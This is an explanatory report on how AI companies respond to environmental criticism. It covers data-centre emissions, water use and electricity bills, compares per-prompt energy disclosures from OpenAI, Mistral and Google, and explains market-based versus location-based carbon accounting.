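# How AI companies respond to environmental criticism, and what it shows about their handling of other harms

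## The environmental costs of AI and who bears them

Artificial intelligence runs in data centres, large buildings full of computers that draw electricity day and night and turn nearly all of it into heat. The companies that build or rent data centres face growing criticism over the buildings' carbon dioxide emissions, air pollution and water use, and over the effect of their electricity demand on other people's power bills. The companies have responded with sustainability reports, certificates, promises, lobbying and counter-arguments. These responses also matter outside environmental policy, because the same companies ask the public to trust them to handle harms that are much harder to measure, such as misuse of AI models.

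In February 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, promised to shield households from the effect of its data centres on electricity prices. In *Covering electricity price increases*, it says it will pay for all the grid upgrades that its data centres need and work to bring new generation online to match their demand. Where the new generation isn't ready, it will estimate how much its demand has raised prices and cover the difference.

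Anthropic made no comparable move on greenhouse gases. Raimonde and Maxwell's *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* (2026) reported in August that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had disclosed its emissions, made a net-zero pledge or published a sustainability report, though Anthropic had joined a coalition that funds carbon removal. A Californian law required large companies to report part of their emissions, with the first reports due on November 10, 2026, according to the law firm WilmerHale's briefing *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). Up to that deadline neither company had issued any carbon report, as Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026) noted. Anthropic had therefore offered to pay for one cost of its data centres without disclosing the size of another. Who bears each cost helps explain the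 difference.

### Why a company can ignore a cost

Economists call a cost that an activity puts on people who neither chose it nor receive anything for it an externality. Suppose a data centre with its own gas turbines earns its owner 100, costs the owner 80 to run, and does 30 of damage to the neighbours' health and the climate. The owner gains 20 and builds it, although society as a whole loses 10. Cleaner power would cost the owner 15 more but prevent 25 of the damage, leaving society 10 better off. The owner would be 15 worse off, however, and competitors that kept using turbines could charge less. The owner will switch only if somebody makes the dirty option cost at least 15 more, whether through a fine, a refused permit, a special electricity rate or lost customers.

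The same reasoning applies to disclosing a cost. Todd Cort, who teaches sustainability at Yale, told Raimonde and Maxwell that if no rule requires a company to mention a large risk and shareholders aren't asking about it, "what incentive do I really have to talk about it?"

This is a default expectation, so only departures from it need a special explanation. A company may depart from it because its founders have convictions, its staff complain, or it expects regulation and moves early. Google and Microsoft set ambitious climate targets around 2020, when US law did not require them to.

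### How large the costs are

Data centres used about 4.6% of US electricity in 2024. That share could nearly triple by 2028, according to government estimates cited in *Big tech was embracing clean energy* (Webber, 2026). Natural gas supplied more than 40% of the power data centres used in 2024. Much of their computing is unrelated to AI, which took an estimated 15 to 20% of data centres' electricity worldwide that year, according to *AI's hidden carbon and water footprint* (VU Amsterdam, 2025). AI's share has presumably grown since.

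*The carbon and water footprints of data centers* (de Vries-Gao, 2025) provides the most useful global estimate for AI alone, with a 2025 carbon footprint of 32.6 to 79.7 million tonnes of CO2 and a water footprint of 312.5 to 764.6 billion litres. New York City emitted 52.2 million tonnes in 2023, near the middle of the carbon range.

In both ranges the top is about 2.45 times the bottom, because the data needed for a closer estimate are missing. Data-centre operators don't separate AI from other work in their environmental reports, and they often don't publish enough to establish even the total, so de Vries-Gao had to approximate. The matching ratios suggest that the spread comes mostly from uncertainty about AI's power draw, since multiplying a low and a high figure for power by one fixed rate for carbon and one for water would produce them. In earlier work de Vries-Gao had put that draw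 at up to 23 gigawatts in 2025, about the United Kingdom's average consumption. Running all year, 23 gigawatts comes to about 200 billion kilowatt-hours, and the upper figures then work out at roughly 400 grams of CO2 and 3.8 litres of water per kilowatt-hour. If this reconstruction is right, the published ranges understate the uncertainty, because the carbon and water rates are uncertain too.

Water estimates disagree even more. A data centre uses water directly, mostly by evaporating it to carry heat away, and indirectly, through the power plants that supply it. Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* puts direct use in the United States at 17 to 19 billion gallons a year (64 to 72 billion litres) and cites an analysis that put indirect use at 211 billion gallons (about 800 billion litres) in 2023. The International Energy Agency's estimate for all the world's data centres that year was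 only 560 billion litres. The two estimates must be measuring different things, probably because they treat power plants differently (for example, in whether they attribute evaporation from a hydroelectric reservoir to the electricity it generates). De Vries-Gao thinks indirect use is three to four times the agency's figure.

Estimates for single companies are projections and are even less certain. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026), a case study of Anthropic, estimates that the sites where the company has contracted capacity will emit 17 to 38 million tonnes of CO2 in 2028, with a middle case of 32 million. The range is wide because outsiders don't know how heavily the machines will be used or how much cooling they will need. The estimate also assumes that new demand on the grid is met by whichever plants can raise their output, currently gas and coal, so it credits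 Anthropic with none of the grid's existing wind and solar. That is a defensible way to treat new demand in the short run. At the average US grid's carbon intensity, the same electricity would produce roughly a quarter less CO2.

The project adds that Anthropic could emit more than Google, Microsoft and Meta combined, based on the three companies' latest figures for emissions from purchased electricity, counted by the grid it came from. Those figures sum to 32.9 million tonnes, so the comparison holds only in the upper part of the range. *State of AI Climate Impact 2026* (Joshi, 2026), a briefing by a critic of the industry, estimates that Anthropic's upcoming projects would emit nearly 20 million tonnes a year. For OpenAI, *Why OpenAI's Climate Impact is a Human Rights Issue* (Nowak and van Veen, 2026) cites research by the think tank Leitmotiv that projects an additional 115.78 million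 tonnes over 2026 to 2030, or about 23 million a year. The two decimal places overstate the projection's precision, and Nowak and van Veen are parties to the dispute, having filed a complaint about OpenAI with the UN's human rights experts. Still, the estimates agree on the order of magnitude, which is tens of millions of tonnes a year for a single leading lab by the end of the decade.

The Better Data Center Project uses a figure of about 105 million tonnes for the US data-centre sector's emissions in 2024. LAist's *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (2026) reports research finding that the 400 largest US data centres emit more in a year than Denmark.

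### Who bears which cost

The climate harm from AI falls on everyone. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne emitted in Texas does the same harm as a tonne emitted anywhere else, and much of that harm will fall on people not yet born. Each person's share of the damage from any one data centre is tiny, so hardly anybody has a reason to spend a year fighting over it, and few courts or agencies would hear them if they did.

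Burning gas also produces nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs, help form smog, and mostly harm people living nearby. Memphis is the best-known case. xAI, now owned by SpaceX, runs its Colossus data centres there on gas turbines, and Raimonde and Maxwell reported that some of these lacked clean-air permits in August 2026. Simple-cycle turbines and engines pollute more for each unit of electricity than modern combined-cycle plants, which use the exhaust heat to drive a second turbine with steam. Simple-cycle turbines and engines make up 80% of the on-site gas capacity that the Better Data Center Project attributes to Anthropic's sites.

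It isn't always clear which company is responsible for a data center's pollution. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, according to *Anthropic Is Now a Worse-Polluting Data Center Company Than Elon Musk* (2026), by the campaign group Climate Power. The group's ranking of the two companies depends on whether SpaceX, as the owner, or Anthropic, as the tenant, is held responsible for a turbine's pollution, but people living nearby are exposed to the same pollution in either case.

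**Water use affects people near both data centres and power plants.** A national total means little, because the same thousand gallons can be trivial in one river basin and serious in another. The Water Foundation found that two-thirds of new US data-centre construction since 2022 has been in areas already under high water stress. Municipal systems supply 97% of data centres' water, and residents can end up paying when those systems need expanding. Generating electricity for data centres also uses water, which burdens people near the power plant, who may live hundreds of miles from the data centre and never hear of it. Cooling without evaporation saves water on site but usually takes more electricity, so a company can shift the burden from people near the data centre to people near the power plant.

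Data centres can raise power bills for ratepayers, meaning everyone who buys electricity from the same grid, and Anthropic described two ways this happens. Connecting a data centre often requires new lines and substations, and utilities may spread that expense over all their customers. New demand also tightens the market, so more expensive plants have to run and the price rises for every buyer. Willison's *Covering electricity price increases from our data centers* quotes a Bloomberg analysis that found wholesale prices up to 267% higher than five years earlier in areas near data centres. That figure is a maximum, and the comparison starts around 2020, when the pandemic had depressed demand, so data centres can't account for all of the increase.

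Economists would treat the two routes differently. A household that pays for someone else's substation bears an externality in the strict sense, while a higher market price is partly a transfer from the household to the power producer. Households are unlikely to care about this distinction, and in practice politicians haven't either.

Reducing one of these harms can worsen another. The surest way to keep a data centre from raising other people's bills is to build it its own power station, which at present usually means burning gas. The Better Data Center Project counted 177 gigawatts of planned on-site gas capacity in the United States. This approach protects ratepayers but harms neighbours and the climate. Anthropic could build on-site gas plants and still keep its pledge to bring new generation online. Yoder (2026), in *Even the 'good guys' of AI are locking in fossil fuels*, reported that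 the company had agreed to spend $3.4 billion on gas-fired engines, the largest known purchase of its kind by an AI lab.

People's means of pushing back differ in the same way. Ratepayers see a bill every month, and they can turn to utility regulators and vote. Neighbours can contest a permit or go to court, and local campaigns stopped 20 US projects in the first quarter of 2026, by the Water Foundation's count. People harmed by climate change have mostly had to rely on disclosure laws, investors and the companies' own promises. These differences suggest that companies will concede most on bills and least on carbon.

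### Three kinds of company

The main hyperscalers, companies that own very large data centres, are Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. All but Meta rent out computing to others. They made climate commitments before the AI boom and have published their emissions for years, so outsiders can compare the two. Webber reported that over roughly the first five years of those commitments, emissions rose by nearly 50% at Google, 33% at Amazon, more than 23% at Microsoft and more than 60% at Meta. Google now calls its 2030 goals a "moonshot".

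OpenAI and Anthropic are AI labs, companies that train leading AI models. They have no old targets to miss, and they rent most of their computing. Renting may let a lab class the emissions from those data centres as its supply chain's and not its own, as Raimonde and Maxwell pointed out. Anthropic's pledge on bills makes a similar distinction. It binds the company directly where it develops data centres with partners, but for capacity it leases from existing ones, Anthropic said only that it was "exploring further ways" to address the effect on prices. The purchase of gas engines suggests that the division between labs and owners is already changing.

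xAI trains its own models in data centres it owns, with turbines on the site, and it has neither the hyperscalers' targets nor a landlord to point to. SpaceX barely mentioned environmental concerns when it sold shares to the public in 2026, and neither that silence nor the criticism of Memphis seems to have hurt the sale.

### Four levels of response, and a test

A company can respond to criticism in four ways, some of which go further than others. It can make a statement, as when Anthropic wrote that the cost of new infrastructure "should fall on the companies that are building it". It can disclose information that lets others check the statement. It can pay for a substation or for people's higher electricity bills. Or it can build, run or release something different from what it otherwise would have. Payment makes people better off, but the company may still build the same data centre in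 the same place with the same turbines.

At every level, the question is whether the company would have taken the same step without the criticism. Nobody can observe what would have happened in 2026 without the critics, so the answer has to come from indirect signs: whether the step came soon after the pressure, whether similar companies that didn't face the pressure also took it, whether the company gave anything up to take it, and whether the company stuck with it after attention moved on.

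Anthropic made its pledge when politicians of both parties were complaining about electricity costs. In January 2026 the White House had appealed to power providers in the Mid-Atlantic region to stop the rise in consumers' costs, and the administration was reportedly drafting a voluntary agreement under which AI firms would offset increases, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The timing suggests that pressure helped. But Anthropic also had its own reasons to pay, since it wants grid connections quickly and used the same announcement to call for faster permitting. The promise most likely to change how the company operates is a less noticed one, to invest in systems that cut the data centres' power use when demand on the grid peaks. A utility could check those cuts on the meter.

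## What companies disclose about energy and water

AI companies voluntarily publish environmental figures in two forms. Annual environmental reports give company-wide totals, usually for emissions, water and electricity. Per-prompt figures give the energy or water used, or the carbon emitted, for one chatbot request.

Companies' annual energy and water totals don't separate AI from their other computing. Per-prompt figures do isolate AI, but they cover only one kind of use, and readers can't calculate a total from them without knowing how many prompts the company serves. Google publishes both, but its per-prompt study doesn't give the number of prompts.

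### Three companies' figures for a prompt

Three companies published per-prompt figures within ten weeks in the summer of 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published OpenAI's in two sentences of a June 10 blog post, which Mytton quotes in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*. In July the French lab Mistral summarised a study of its Large 2 model in *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025). Google published *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang et al., 2025) in August.

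| | OpenAI | Mistral | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | "average" ChatGPT query | 400-token reply (about 300 words) | "median" Gemini text prompt |
| Electricity | 0.34 Wh | not given | 0.24 Wh |
| Carbon (CO2e) | not given | 1.14 g | 0.03 g |
| Water | 0.000085 gallons (0.32 ml) | 45 ml | 0.26 ml |
| Making the hardware | not stated | included | included in carbon only |
| Training the model | not stated | reported separately | excluded |

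Only Google explained step by step how it got its number. It metered the power supplies of the machines that served Gemini, added the data centre's overhead for cooling and power conversion, and divided by the number of prompts. The AI chips accounted for 0.14 Wh, the ordinary processors and memory beside them for 0.06, idle reserve machines for 0.02, and overhead for another 0.02. Many earlier benchmarks had counted little besides the chips. If Google had done the same and included only its most efficient data centres, it would have reported 0.10 Wh. It chose the broader measure and published a figure 2.4 times as large, which counts in its favour.

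Google's "median" is the average energy per prompt for one model, rather than the energy used by the middle prompt itself. Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model behind Gemini, ranked the models from lowest to highest energy use, and reported the average for the model that served the middle prompt. If 60% of prompts went to a small model that used 0.24 Wh each and 40% to a reasoning model that used 5 Wh, this method would report 0.24 Wh, although the average prompt would use about 2.1 Wh, nine times as much. The real split isn't public. The researchers preferred a median because a small subset of prompts uses a disproportionate share of the energy and would distort an average. A median is sensible for describing a typical user, but a grid planner needs the average, which can be multiplied by the number of prompts to get the total.

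PC Gamer reported in *'They’re just hiding the critical information'* that two researchers whose estimates Google had cited objected to the study. Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, pointed out that Google counted only the water its data centres evaporate, but compared that figure with Ren's estimate of up to 50 ml, which included water used at power plants. Ren and Alex de Vries-Gao, the VU Amsterdam researcher who made the global estimates of AI's footprint, also objected that Google had compared its median with their averages, and that its carbon figure credited it for clean power it had bought.

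The carbon objection roughly triples the result. At 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, the average emissions of the grids that actually supply Google's data centres, the prompt would produce about 0.09 grams instead of 0.03. The water objection is right about which water to count, but it explains little of the gap with Ren's estimate. If direct and indirect water together come to 3.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, the rate implied by the top of de Vries-Gao's global range, 0.24 Wh uses about 0.9 ml, which is more than three times Google's number but only about a fiftieth of Ren's 50 ml. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the model, since Ren's team studied GPT-3, which dates from 2020.

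Mistral included the manufacture of servers and used the emissions of the local grid, as the critics wanted Google to do. The French ecological transition agency and the consultancy Carbone 4 worked on the study, and two other consultancies reviewed it. Its carbon figure is 38 times Google's, and its water figure is about 170 times Google's. The boundary explains part of the difference. Large 2 may also use more electricity per reply, but Mistral published no watt-hours, so nobody can separate the two effects. It gave a total for the model of 20,400 tonnes of CO2e and 281,000 cubic metres of water "after 18 months of usage". The wording doesn't make clear whether that covers only training or some use as well. If it covers only training, the carbon total equals the emissions from about 18 billion replies.

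Altman did not explain how he got his figure. Mytton listed what a reader would need to know, including which model Altman meant, whether cooling counted, and whether the water figure included water used by power plants, but still called the post a small step in the right direction. Google's researchers complained that without a method, the number could not be compared with others. Altman's figure is still probably about right. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collected 134 published estimates and adjusted them to a common boundary. Five independent estimates for ordinary chat systems agreed within a factor of 1.8, and the central value for a short answer was 0.34 Wh.

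### Where the higher estimates came from

Before 2025, the usual figure for the energy used by a ChatGPT request was 3 Wh, or "ten times a Google search". *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) traces it to a 2023 interview in which John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, guessed that an exchange with a language model cost ten times as much as a keyword search. De Vries-Gao combined this guess with Google's 2009 figure for the energy used by a search to get 3 Wh. Of the 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy use in the paper's sample, 53 repeated the 3 Wh figure or the comparison with search.

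The critics' figure of 3 Wh per prompt was weakly supported, and for ChatGPT in 2025 it was about nine times too high. But Google's own study is a reason to judge them less harshly. Elsworth and colleagues reported that the energy used by the median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, mostly because of changes to the models. That implies the median prompt used about 8 Wh in May 2024, so an estimate of 3 Wh that spring would have been too low for Gemini. Google published nothing at the time that could have corrected it.

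A fall that steep also makes per-prompt figures go out of date quickly. Google's measurement dates from May 2025, and in October 2026 the three companies' figures from that summer were still the only ones of their kind in Bahi's collection. Newer numbers come from outside the companies. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. An American household would have to send more than 400 such messages a day to add 1% to its energy use.

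### From one prompt to the gigawatts

RTInsights' *AI Prompts are Real-Time Energy Pits* cites an estimate that ChatGPT handles 2.5 billion requests a day. At 0.34 Wh each, those requests would use 850 megawatt-hours a day, an average draw of about 35 megawatts. At Ostrovsky's figure of 0.6 Wh, the average draw would be about 63 megawatts.

Neither figure is large by the industry's standards. Ostrovsky reports that a single Meta data centre due in early 2028 will have a capacity of 1.7 gigawatts, nearly 50 times the 35 megawatts, and that AI computing worldwide already draws tens of gigawatts. On these numbers, if people used the world's most popular chatbot only for average text queries, it would account for well under 1% of AI's electricity use. People don't need to worry about their own short questions to a chatbot. But the per-prompt figure does little to explain why companies are building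 so much, because most of the electricity must be going to uses it leaves out.

One omission is training. The final training run of xAI's Grok 4 used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year, and final runs make up less than a quarter of what labs such as OpenAI spend on computing for research and development. The rest goes to experiments and unreleased models. How much of this development energy to add to each prompt depends on how many prompts the model will serve over its lifetime, which no developer of a leading model discloses. In a worked example for a company that buys AI services, *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) attributes between 32% and 56% of the footprint to training, depending on the model's lifetime use.

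Company disclosures also omit long reasoning. Some models write thousands of words before they answer, and each word uses energy. Bahi's central value for a reasoning answer is 4.7 Wh, with a range from 1.1 to 34. Nine of the ten estimates behind it come from one modelling study, so it depends heavily on that study's assumptions. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) uses a figure of 33.8 Wh for a long prompt to GPT-5 with the reasoning turned up, about a hundred times Altman's figure for an average query.

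Agents, which carry out a task in many steps, use still more because they call the model repeatedly, and each call includes the history of the task so far. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) cites production data in which the median request from GitHub's coding agent contained about 68,000 tokens (fragments of words) of context, against 750 to 1,050 for a chat. Only about 5,000 of the agent's tokens were new, and providers avoid much of the computation by storing results for text the model has already processed.

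*Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) found that the saving isn't complete. The study logged ten weeks of coding with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at an industrial research site, covering 752 tasks and 0.99 billion tokens. Its energy estimate, which treats stored and fresh tokens separately, was about 25 times that of EcoLogits, a widely used public calculator. It also estimated that starting each task with an empty history would have cut the energy by about 60%. Both totals are modeled, and Anthropic publishes no energy data that could show which is closer.

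Bahi's central values are 150 Wh for one task delegated to a coding agent and 124 Wh for a short video clip. The agent figure is rough because it comes from analysts who multiplied the token counts in their own logs by an assumed energy per token. Bahi also notes that if a billion people each use some number of watt-hours a day, dividing that number by 24 gives the average draw in gigawatts. One agent task per person per day would need about 6 gigawatts, and one video clip about 5. A published average for text queries can therefore stay low, or even fall, while the company's electricity use climbs steeply.

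### The 2026 company reports

The annual reports cover everything, but not every company publishes one. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all reported higher emissions and water use in the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test*, although Amazon's water use fell slightly at the sites it runs itself. De Vries-Gao ranked the companies for Axios on transparency alone, with Meta first, Google and Microsoft roughly level behind it, and Amazon last. Meta's 2026 report wasn't out yet, so its place depended on earlier disclosures. The ranking is one researcher's judgement, and no company leads on every measure.

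Microsoft improved its disclosure the most. Its new report gives water and power figures for individual data centres, which de Vries-Gao called "a significant improvement in transparency". Google and Meta already reported water withdrawals for each municipality, but only once a data centre was running, as Latitude Media's *Amazon finally reports its annual water use at data centers* noted. Residents usually want the figures earlier, while officials are still deciding whether to let the company build.

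**Amazon first published a water total in June 2026, reporting that its data centres withdrew 2.5 billion gallons in 2025.** Google, Meta and Microsoft had reported such totals since at least 2020. Amazon preferred to talk about efficiency, and said it used 0.12 litres per kilowatt-hour against an industry average of 0.84. Brandon Oyer, who heads energy and water for Amazon's cloud business in the Americas, told Latitude Media that total volumes are "just big numbers". The efficiency is real. Amazon says it cools with outside air about 90% of the time and has designed servers that tolerate more heat, so it evaporates water only above roughly 85°F. But the effect on a river basin depends on the total withdrawn, and a company that doubles its computing while halving its water use per unit takes as much as before.

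Amazon also compared its total water withdrawals with the water Americans use on lawns and gardens, which is over 1,300 times as much. But lawns are spread across the country, while Amazon draws its water from particular places that its total doesn't identify.

De Vries-Gao ranked Amazon last because it publishes the fewest metrics and doesn't reveal how much electricity it uses. Readers can roughly estimate the total from two water figures that Amazon does publish. Dividing 2.5 billion gallons (9.5 billion litres) by 0.12 litres per kilowatt-hour gives about 79 billion kilowatt-hours. Amazon describes the rate as water per kilowatt-hour of server use, so this excludes electricity for cooling and other overhead. Amazon's *2025 Year in Review* puts that overhead at 14%, which would bring the total to about 90 billion kilowatt-hours, an average of roughly 10 gigawatts. The estimate assumes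 that both water figures cover the same sites, and leased buildings could make it inaccurate.

Google declines to publish a water-efficiency figure for the whole company. It argues that a global average hides its policy of using less water where water is scarce, which is a fair point about averages. De Vries-Gao estimates from Google's own data that it would come last on this measure. The per-prompt study did give a rate of 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour for the data centres that run Google's language models, nearly ten times Amazon's rate. *Amazon reveals exactly how much water its data centers used last year* (Hale, 2026) reports that Amazon claimed to use far less water than Google when it released its figures. Other companies have probably noticed that rivals can quote any rate they publish.

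Meta is the only company that reports how much water power plants use to generate its electricity. De Vries-Gao calculated from its 2025 disclosures that this indirect use was about 24 times what Meta's data centres used themselves, but cautioned that nobody knows whether the ratio is typical. National estimates for the United States imply a ratio of 11 or 12. Meta's is perhaps higher because its data centres use little water directly.

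Peter Gleick, who co-founded the Pacific Institute, a water research group in California, told Axios that holding companies responsible for indirect water use is "probably not totally fair". He still thought the question legitimate and expected it to push companies towards wind and solar, which need little water. His doubt has some basis, since power companies choose the plants and their cooling. But power companies also choose the fuel, and the same technology companies have for years reported the carbon from electricity they buy, as Scope 2 emissions. Technology companies can also choose where to build and which power to contract for. A report that covers only direct water use would also miss the water use that electric chillers shift to power plants. Amazon estimates that chillers typically need 25% to 35% more electricity.

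No law requires most of this detail and no common standard governs it.

### Disclosure about the models themselves

The trend in disclosure is worse for individual models. Luccioni and colleagues sorted 754 notable AI models released from 2010 to early 2025 into three groups: those whose developers had published energy or emissions figures, those whose developers had published enough information, such as the amount of computing used or the model itself, for outsiders to estimate those figures, and those with neither. No developer reported energy or emissions directly before 2019. The share of models with published figures peaked at 10% in 2022, then dropped sharply as companies turned models into commercial products after ChatGPT's release. By early 2025, developers published neither kind of information for most new models.

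The team then weighted models by how much people use them, with data from OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models. In May 2025, 84% of the tokens went through models with no environmental disclosure, 14% through models whose impact outsiders could estimate, and 2% through models with published figures. Only one of the 20 most used models, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, had direct figures. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers, so the percentages may not hold for the public at large. The data also predate all three per-prompt disclosures, but those would have changed little because neither Altman nor Google named the model behind the number, so developers can't use either figure to choose between models.

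*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on 100 indicators of openness, covering subjects such as training data, energy use, environmental impact and the effects of a model after release. The researchers ask companies to fill in a report, gather public information on those that don't, and let companies respond before publication. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

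The fall from 58 to 40 overstates the change, because the researchers rewrote the indicators and added new companies in 2025. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported the computing, energy and carbon behind its flagship model in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI 14. Mistral lost 37 in the year it published the most complete environmental study of any lab, so a company that is open about carbon isn't necessarily open about other things.

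### The labs that publish no footprint

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now part of SpaceX) had published no company-wide footprint when Raimonde and Maxwell asked them about it in August 2026. Anthropic replied that it was working with Watershed, a carbon-accounting firm, to measure its emissions ahead of California's reporting deadline. OpenAI said it was coordinating with its data-centre partners and had a sustainability steering committee. SpaceX didn't respond. OpenAI and Anthropic were both recruiting for the work, and Anthropic had hired a Salesforce veteran to build up its reporting.

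A company can add up its electricity use without a standard way to measure emissions from training a model or making its chips. Maura Hodge, who leads sustainability work at the accounting firm KPMG, correctly told Raimonde and Maxwell that no such standard existed, and companies could use this as an excuse not to disclose. Mistral, which has far less money than OpenAI, said the same in 2025 but still published its results, calling them a first approximation.

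Commercial secrecy is a better reason to withhold energy figures. Energy per token shows roughly what a reply costs to produce, and so how much profit a company makes on it. Google got around this by publishing one aggregate figure for an unnamed model. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* argues that withholding the data hurts providers anyway, because outside benchmarks miss the efficiencies of running at scale and overstate the energy of a reply by 4 to 20 times. In its example, a company that spends $100,000 a year on a leading model would report 13.4 tonnes of CO2e if it estimated from its spending, and 3.2 to 4.5 tonnes if it used data from the provider.

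If that is right, the labs have been passing up a chance to look better. They may not care enough to do the work. Another explanation, which fits what companies do publish, is that per-unit figures make them look better than totals would. Altman gave the energy used by an average query but not the number of queries, and Amazon didn't publish its total water use until 2026, well after its efficiency had improved.

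In June 2026 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed an AI Environmental Transparency Initiative. *'It is time to come clean'* (St. John, 2026) reported that he wanted AI companies to measure and disclose their carbon, water and land use, and to run on renewable power by 2030. He repeated the call in July. The UN can't compel companies to comply. Amazon's chief sustainability officer, Kara Hurst, had already told Axios that everyone building data centres should disclose their footprint and that Amazon would "love to see one holistic interoperable standard". Amazon could publish its electricity use without waiting for that standard.

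### Rivals, neighbours and customers

Rivals' disclosures alone seem to have little effect on what a company publishes. Amazon's three main competitors reported water totals for at least five years before it did. It followed in June 2026, when communities across the United States were opposing data centres over water, and Oyer acknowledged that people were demanding more transparency. Microsoft published figures for individual sites that summer, the kind of information a town council would ask for. The timing suggests that local opposition prompted the disclosures, though Amazon also had a favourable figure to report by then, having cut its water use per kilowatt-hour by 52% since 2021.

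Rivalry may have mattered more for the per-prompt figures. Three companies published theirs within ten weeks, and Google's paper discussed the other two companies' numbers. Savannah Goodman, who leads Google's advanced energy labs, gave a different reason, that text prompts were "the most consistent request we've gotten", according to Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025). Google published only after its 33-fold improvement. Axios also noted that the company's total emissions had risen 11% in 2024, mostly through its supply chain, which no per-prompt figure would show.

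Boris Gamazaychikov, who co-wrote *Misinformation by Omission*, expects customers to force companies to disclose more, since consumer brands have to report the emissions of the services they buy. His new firm, Sustainable AI Group, advises such customers, so he stands to benefit if he is right. The transparency index gives his prediction some support. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored well above those that sell to the public, and took the top three places in 2025. Direct requests also seem to work. When the index's researchers first requested reports, in 2024, 14 companies sent them, and each company scored in both years revealed something new. But AI21 Labs, one of the top three in 2025, stopped reporting its energy and carbon, and its business customers evidently didn't object enough to make it continue.

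## Certificates, offsets and water replenishment

Google used 37% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024 but reported 2% lower emissions from its own operations, according to ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals “Getting Harder”*. Accounting rules allow this because companies report the emissions from the electricity they buy (Scope 2) in two ways, and buying clean power lowers one figure but not the other. Companies also pay for projects that take carbon out of the air or return water to rivers, and count the results against their emissions or water use.

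### How reported emissions fall while power use rises

Suppose a data centre uses 1 terawatt-hour (TWh) a year, or a million megawatt-hours (MWh), on a grid that emits 400 kilograms of CO2 per MWh. Multiplying the two gives its location-based emissions, 400,000 tonnes a year. The company can lower this figure only by using less electricity or using it on a cleaner grid.

Market-based emissions depend on what the company has bought. A wind farm earns a renewable energy certificate for every megawatt-hour it generates, and its owner can sell the electricity to one customer and the certificate to another. If the data centre's owner buys a million certificates from a wind farm in another state, it can count all its electricity as wind power. It can then report market-based emissions of zero, even though the gas plants near the data centre burn as much fuel as before.

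Suppose the company covers half of its 1 TWh with certificates in the first year and reports 200,000 tonnes. In the second year it doubles its use to 2 TWh and covers 80% of it. The remaining 0.4 TWh produces 160,000 tonnes, so the company reports a 20% cut, while its location-based emissions have doubled to 800,000 tonnes.

The rules match certificates to consumption over a year, so wind power from a stormy night in March can cover electricity used on a still evening in August. Under hourly matching, a certificate would cover only electricity used in the same hour the wind power was generated. The data centre runs day and night, so even with certificates for the full 1 TWh it uses, it would have a surplus in some hours and a shortage in others. If clean supply covered 60% of its use hour by hour, the other 400,000 MWh would count at the grid's emissions rate, and its market-based emissions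 would be 160,000 tonnes.

Once the wind farm's owner has sold the certificates, other customers on its grid should treat their electricity as dirtier, because somebody else has claimed the wind power. The *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* that Ernst & Young wrote for Alphabet, Google's parent company, notes that comprehensive figures for the mix left over after such claims exist only for Europe. Elsewhere, two customers may count the same megawatt-hour as clean.

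The location-based method is also flawed, because companies get almost no credit under it for financing clean power. A company that pays for a large new wind farm beside its data centre barely changes the average emissions of the regional grid, so its location-based figure barely moves.

### The four companies' two figures

The latest available figures for each company come from Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026*, Meta's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* (2025), and Ernst & Young's reports for Alphabet and Amazon.

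| | Period | Location-based (million tonnes CO2e) | Market-based (million tonnes CO2e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 2025 | 21.82 | 3.74 |
| Google | 2025 | 15.15 | 2.82 |
| Microsoft | year to June 2025 | 12.03 | 2.71 |
| Meta | 2024 | 5.97 | 0.001 |

The four companies' combined emissions are about 55 million tonnes using the location-based method and 9 million using the market-based method. Meta's market-based figure is 1,358 tonnes, less than 0.025% of its location-based figure.

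The gap between the methods is widest in North America, where companies can easily buy contracts and certificates. Microsoft's emissions there were 6.27 million tonnes by the location-based method and 1,232 tonnes by the market-based method. Google's market-based figure was 93% below its location-based figure in North America but only 16% below in Asia-Pacific. Land for wind and solar is scarce in Singapore, Taiwan and Japan, and carbon-free power covered 13% of Google's Asia-Pacific electricity use by the company's hourly measure, according to S&P Global (2026).

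Google and Microsoft claim to match 100% of their electricity with renewable energy, even though each reports market-based emissions of well over 2 million tonnes. The percentage comes from a more generous formula than the one used for emissions. Google adds up the renewable power it buys under contract or generates on site and the renewable share of the grids it uses, then divides by its total consumption worldwide. A surplus in Texas can therefore make up for a shortage in Taiwan. Amazon also counts the renewable power already on the grid.

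Microsoft is an example of how far the two measures can diverge. It matched all but 2.5 TWh of its electricity with contracts and other renewable purchases. If that remainder had caused all 2.71 million tonnes of its market-based emissions, each megawatt-hour would have emitted more than a tonne, which is worse than a typical coal plant. Some of the matched power must therefore count towards Microsoft's renewable target without reducing its Scope 2 figure.

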